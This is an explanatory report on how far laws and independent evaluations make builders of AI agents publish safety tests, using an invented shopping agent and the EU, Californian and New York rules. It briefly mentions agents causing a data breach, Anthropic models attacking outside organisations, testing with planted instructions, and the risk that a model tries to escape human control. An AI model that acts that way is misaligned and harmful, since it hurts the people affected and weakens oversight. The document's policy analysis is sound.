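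On 2 December, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fared worst. Trolley's builder could use such a comparison when choosing a model, but it would be less useful to a customer choosing between two shopping agents that run on the same model.

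Evaluators can test open-weight models without asking the developer for access or permission to publish. METR has done this with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. But evaluators working this way can't see internal incidents or how the developer trained the model. Sellers of finished agents usually control the access that customers get, but a tester could still buy Trolley and try it on copies of shop websites. This would cost less than placing staff inside the start-up, and the start-up couldn't limit the tester to favourable tests.

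### Trade secrets and confidential reports

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much trade secrecy can keep from readers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. For this assessment, it could redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the narrow categories it announced in October.

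Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Evaluators can still criticize a company's safety claims when some material is redacted. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Redactions can also leave important evidence in place. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents used inside Anthropic,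 Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

One compromise is tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a summary and a smaller group gets the full evidence. Transluce, for example, will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This protects trade secrets and lets somebody with authority over the company read everything. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governing structure, so outsiders have to trust it. Anthropic gave METR confidential evidence that it refused to give a committee of MPs, so METR's readers can't check the reasoning.

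Cotra argues that the evidence itself should be public, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgements they can't examine. Companies don't yet make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. When the methods are this uncertain, other experts need to see the evidence to find mistakes in the evaluators' reasoning. The trade secrets objection is still valid for details of how a company trains its most advanced models, since publishing them could help competitors build equally dangerous systems.

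That argument is much weaker for agents like Trolley. A competitor would learn little of commercial value from Trolley's spending limits, its rate of wrong orders or the share of attacks that succeed. The start-up could publish these, and show its test methods and the flaws it has fixed to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, much as HubSpot already shares its security documents. An outside tester could see everything, including flaws the start-up hasn't yet fixed.

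Small builders are unlikely to attract a resident team from METR, but they may not need one. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. For Trolley, a security company could keep a private set of test orders and planted instructions, test each major version with them and publish the results. The company would need a copy of the product with a test payment card and permission to attack it, but not access to the start-up's internal messages or the model's training data.

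## What do laws and official standards require?

As of December 2026, neither the EU, California, nor New York generally requires an agent's builder to publish safety tests of it. Their main AI safety laws apply to the companies that train the most powerful models, and much of the information they require goes only to authorities. However, one EU rule that applies directly to agents has, since August 2026, required companies to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI.

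| Rule | Who must comply | What they must publish | What authorities or customers receive | Incident reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developer | Summary of training data | Technical documentation | For the most advanced models | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, disclosure of AI | Agent builder | Nothing, but the agent must give notice when it deals with people | Nothing specific | No | In force since August 2026 |
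| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Agent builder and deploying business | Entry in an EU database | Documentation and instructions for use | Yes | From December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Model developer | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Model developer | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Further details for the state regulator | Yes | From January 2027 |
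| US federal bill, the FRONTIER Act | Largest model developers | Safety framework | Outside audits | Yes | Not law |

### Europe's rules for models

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, distinguishes general-purpose models from AI systems, such as agents that run on those models, and assigns duties by role. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as a company that develops a model or system, or has somebody develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. If a shop uses HubSpot's Breeze to answer customers, OpenAI is the provider of the model, HubSpot the provider of the agent, and the shop the deployer.

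Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, but the public doesn't see it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under the Commission's *Article 53*, they must also give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems.

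Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* reproduces the list of what these companies must receive. The list includes the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system that can use it and the rules on acceptable use, but not safety test results or past incidents. The start-up behind Trolley, the invented shopping agent, might therefore still have to answer some of its customers' most important questions with "not available from the model developer".

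According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out detailed measures for meeting these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET notes that it reduces a company's administrative burden.

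A company that signs the Code must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before releasing the model, according to the law firm BCLP. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing it would help to assess or reduce large-scale risks. Under the Code, developers should also test a model with tools and scaffolding similar to those in its expected use. The AI Office could therefore receive good evidence about how a model behaves as an agent, and buyers of the agent might never see that evidence.

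Signatories to the Code must report serious incidents to authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). BCLP says the deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify Australia after finding the Medicare breach, so a deadline like this could make reporting much faster. But the reports go to authorities, who would still have to warn the website's owner. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before release, except for tests in real-world conditions, and companies could disagree about whether the exemption covers an internal agent that strays onto the live internet.

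### Europe's disclosure rule for agents

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this requirement to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence, negotiate contracts or buy things. In the Commission's view, an agent must disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting.

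The company that provides an agent is responsible for making sure it tells people that it is an AI. If customers use the agent in so many ways that the provider can't predict whether it will interact with people, the European Commission expects it to disclose this wherever such contact is reasonably likely. Staufer and colleagues found that enterprise platforms mostly leave disclosure to the customer, which conflicts with the Commission's position. HubSpot, for example, would have to build the notice into Breeze. A shop that modifies the agent and puts it into service under its own name can also become a provider, with the same duty.

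The guidelines give several practical examples:

- An email that an agent writes and sends could have an AI label at the top.
- A notice in the terms and conditions is insufficient on its own, and so is a vague word such as "assistant".
- One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. Reminders may be necessary in riskier settings, such as financial advice, or to keep people aware of what an agent is doing.
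- The provider needs no notice if the use of AI is obvious, as with a coding assistant available only to professional developers.
- If an employee properly reviews an AI draft and sends it as their own message, the rule doesn't apply.

The last example matters for HubSpot's Prospecting Agent. Its emails wouldn't need the label if a salesperson read and sent each one, but they would if the agent sent them automatically, even if a human could step in.

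The rule does much less for websites because it excludes exchanges between machines that aren't meant to reach a person. It probably doesn't apply when an agent buys a suitcase by clicking through a shop's checkout, but it would apply if the agent opened a live chat with the shop's staff. The Commission suggests that agents could prove their identity with verifiable credentials where feasible, but Article 50 doesn't require them to sign their requests.

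Compliance with Article 50 also won't necessarily show up in the Index, because the Index covers what companies have documented, while the Commission wants a notice during the interaction. An agent could identify itself in every first message and still have an empty field. A help page could also fill the field for an agent that breaks the law by sending unlabeled emails.

A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to the authorities. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the model, such as ChatGPT Agent, and national authorities supervise most others.

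The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what Article 50 means. The Commission's demand that agents disclose whom they act for may be open to challenge, because the basic duty in Article 50 is only to let people know they are interacting with AI.

### Which European dates changed?

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The disclosure rule for agents still took effect on 2 August, including for products already on sale. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that older systems had until 2 December to meet a separate requirement to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video they generate.

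The longer delay applies to high-risk systems. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (originally 2 August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products (originally 2 August 2027).

This delay matters for agents because the high-risk rules apply to the whole system, including its tools and the ways people can oversee it. An agent that screens job applicants, for example, could fall under these rules, and its provider would then have to manage its risks, document its performance, allow for human oversight and report serious incidents. But most of the documentation would go to authorities and to the business using the agent. The rules would not normally cover a general shopping agent.

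Even then, most everyday mistakes wouldn't count as serious incidents. The definition in Osborne Clarke's text covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. A duplicate train ticket wouldn't qualify, but a leak of private emails might, as a breach of fundamental rights.

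### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model they release, a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

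Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a hijacked agent emptied one customer's bank account, the harm would be far below this threshold. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition of these incidents is also narrow and mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

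New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will have similar effects from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026. The law firm Cooley writes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the amended law closely follows California's, with a few important differences. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the stricter duties now depend on a developer's revenue, as in California, instead of computing power.

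Both laws require large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk, according to Davis Polk. New York's deadline for reporting an incident is shorter, at 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York has also given its financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce further rules. The regulator could ask for more detail later, but mainly from the same large developers.

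Most of these requirements don't apply to a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* adds that RAISE doesn't regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class. HubSpot wouldn't have to file a report just because its Breeze agent runs on an OpenAI model, and neither would a shop that uses Breeze.

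### Can federal law override the states?

President Donald Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* points out that an executive order can't override state law on its own. Congress would have to pass a statute, or a court would have to strike the state law down.

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to suspend it, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains. The law covers businesses that deploy AI as well as developers, so if Colorado lost, other states might be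 discouraged from passing laws that cover businesses using agents, even if SB 53 survived.

In Congress, Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) published a draft AI bill in June that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By then, Illinois had also passed a bill on frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The two sponsors later turned part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act and narrowed its effect on state law. According to Capitol Releases, the act would mainly require published safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports to a new official in the Commerce Department.

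Near the end of September, Congress seemed unlikely to act before the November elections, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would add outside audits, which SB 53 doesn't require. But like SB 53, it mainly covers the largest developers and the most advanced models, so it would do little to help someone choose between two browser agents.

### NIST, Singapore and China

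NIST, the US standards institute, cannot make companies publish anything. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards and research on the security and identity of agents. A common standard for identifying agents could help with disputes like the one between Amazon and Perplexity, but following it would be voluntary.

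Singapore's guidance covers the finished agent more directly. In January 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI for organisations that build or deploy agents. It advises them to limit an agent's tools and access to data, decide which actions need human approval, test the agent before deployment and monitor it afterwards. It also recommends telling users what an agent can do and training them to oversee it. These steps cover much of what a buyer would want evidence of, but the framework is voluntary, and an organisation can follow it without publishing its test results or reporting incidents to the government.

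China has binding rules, but the two that apply most clearly to agents mainly cover generated content. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and training data. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. These rules may require a label on a product review written by an agent, but they don't require the developer to publish how often the agent makes errors such as buying the wrong product.

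### How the rules apply to three agents

Suppose ChatGPT Agent, Trolley and a Breeze agent set up by a shop are on sale in the EU and the United States. Only ChatGPT Agent comes from the company that trained its model. The table shows which of the Index's eight safety fields SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice would fill if OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent today with a new frontier model.

| Safety field | ChatGPT Agent | Trolley | Breeze |
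|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Partly, through OpenAI's safety framework | No | No |
| Sandboxing | No | No | No |
| Risks evaluated | Catastrophic risks from the model | No | No |
| Internal safety evaluations | Summary for the model | No | No |
| Third-party testing | Outsiders' part in assessing the model | No | No |
| Benchmarks | No | No | No |
| Bug bounty | Partly, a channel for reporting incidents | No | No |
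| Known incidents | No, reports go to authorities | No | No |

Even five partial answers is a generous count for ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI could comply with SB 53 by publishing a report that hardly mentions the browser or the approval settings. If OpenAI launched a new agent on a model it had already released, SB 53 wouldn't require a new report unless it had substantially modified the model.

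Trolley's start-up would have to make the agent disclose that it is AI when it deals with people in the EU, and HubSpot would have to do the same for Breeze. This disclosure falls under the Index's ecosystem interaction category, so it fills none of the eight safety fields. None of these laws would require the shop to report on an ordinary customer service agent. The shop could switch off approvals and connect its customer records without telling anyone how it had tested the result.

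The laws therefore leave much of the gap in the Index unfilled. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for at least ten of the 30 agents and all four of the published agent-specific evaluations, and they are among the main companies that SB 53 covers. The law requires some of what they already do, which would make it harder for them to stop publishing. Enterprise agents have the largest share of empty safety fields, but most of the companies that sell them haven't trained a frontier model, so SB 53 doesn't cover them.

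SB 53 and RAISE focus on models because they are meant to prevent catastrophes such as attacks with biological weapons, and testing the model suits that purpose. These tests do much less to prevent leaked emails and mistaken payments, which depend more on the finished agent.

### Should the law require more?

Staufer and colleagues argue that the empty fields show companies are largely failing to meet existing expectations of transparency. They say this suggests that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that "structured requirements may be needed", but they don't propose a particular law.

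The case for a binding rule is strongest where competition discourages companies from publishing safety results. If Trolley's builder reports that 5% of attacks on it succeed while a competitor publishes nothing, buyers may choose the competitor, even though its agent could be much worse. A rule that applied to both would remove this disadvantage. It would also help people who never chose the agent, such as someone who receives its sales email, because they can't demand test results before the agent contacts them.

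A common objection to early standards is that they may require the wrong tests, and experience with agents supports this worry. A law written in 2025 with a list of required tests would probably have left out the ambiguous cybersecurity exercises that Anthropic added only after its models had attacked outside organisations. Companies might then have focused on the listed tests. Among agents in the Index, documented compliance with outside standards is already far more common than published safety test results, which shows how this can happen.

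A vague law also causes problems. When Hochul signed the first version of RAISE, she complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Lawmakers could partly avoid both problems by requiring builders to publish which tests they ran on the finished agent and the results, or to state that they ran none. Builders could then change their tests as agents change. Some would choose easy tests, but buyers could at least see which ones they chose.

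Opponents can also argue that general law already protects people. The AI Act leaves EU consumer and product safety law in place, and the European Commission notes that sellers may not mislead consumers about a product's main characteristics, including by omitting information. A company that advertised a shopping agent as safe from hijacking when its own tests showed otherwise could already be breaking the law. But these rules protect consumers, and Trolley's customers are businesses. The rules also don't require companies to run tests.

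A new EU directive on product liability will help some people after an accident. It treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for injuries, damaged property and destroyed personal data, and a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the duplicate train ticket. Any evidence would also emerge only after the harm, too late to help the person decide whether to use the agent.

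In the United States, a disclosure law could also face a constitutional challenge. According to the law firm Manatt, the federal task force has been considering First Amendment arguments against state AI laws, including SB 53. The firm considers the government's legal theories powerful in the abstract but fragile or untested in practice. A rule that requires a company to report facts, such as the number of test orders and duplicate payments, would probably be easier to defend than one that requires it to describe its own product as dangerous.
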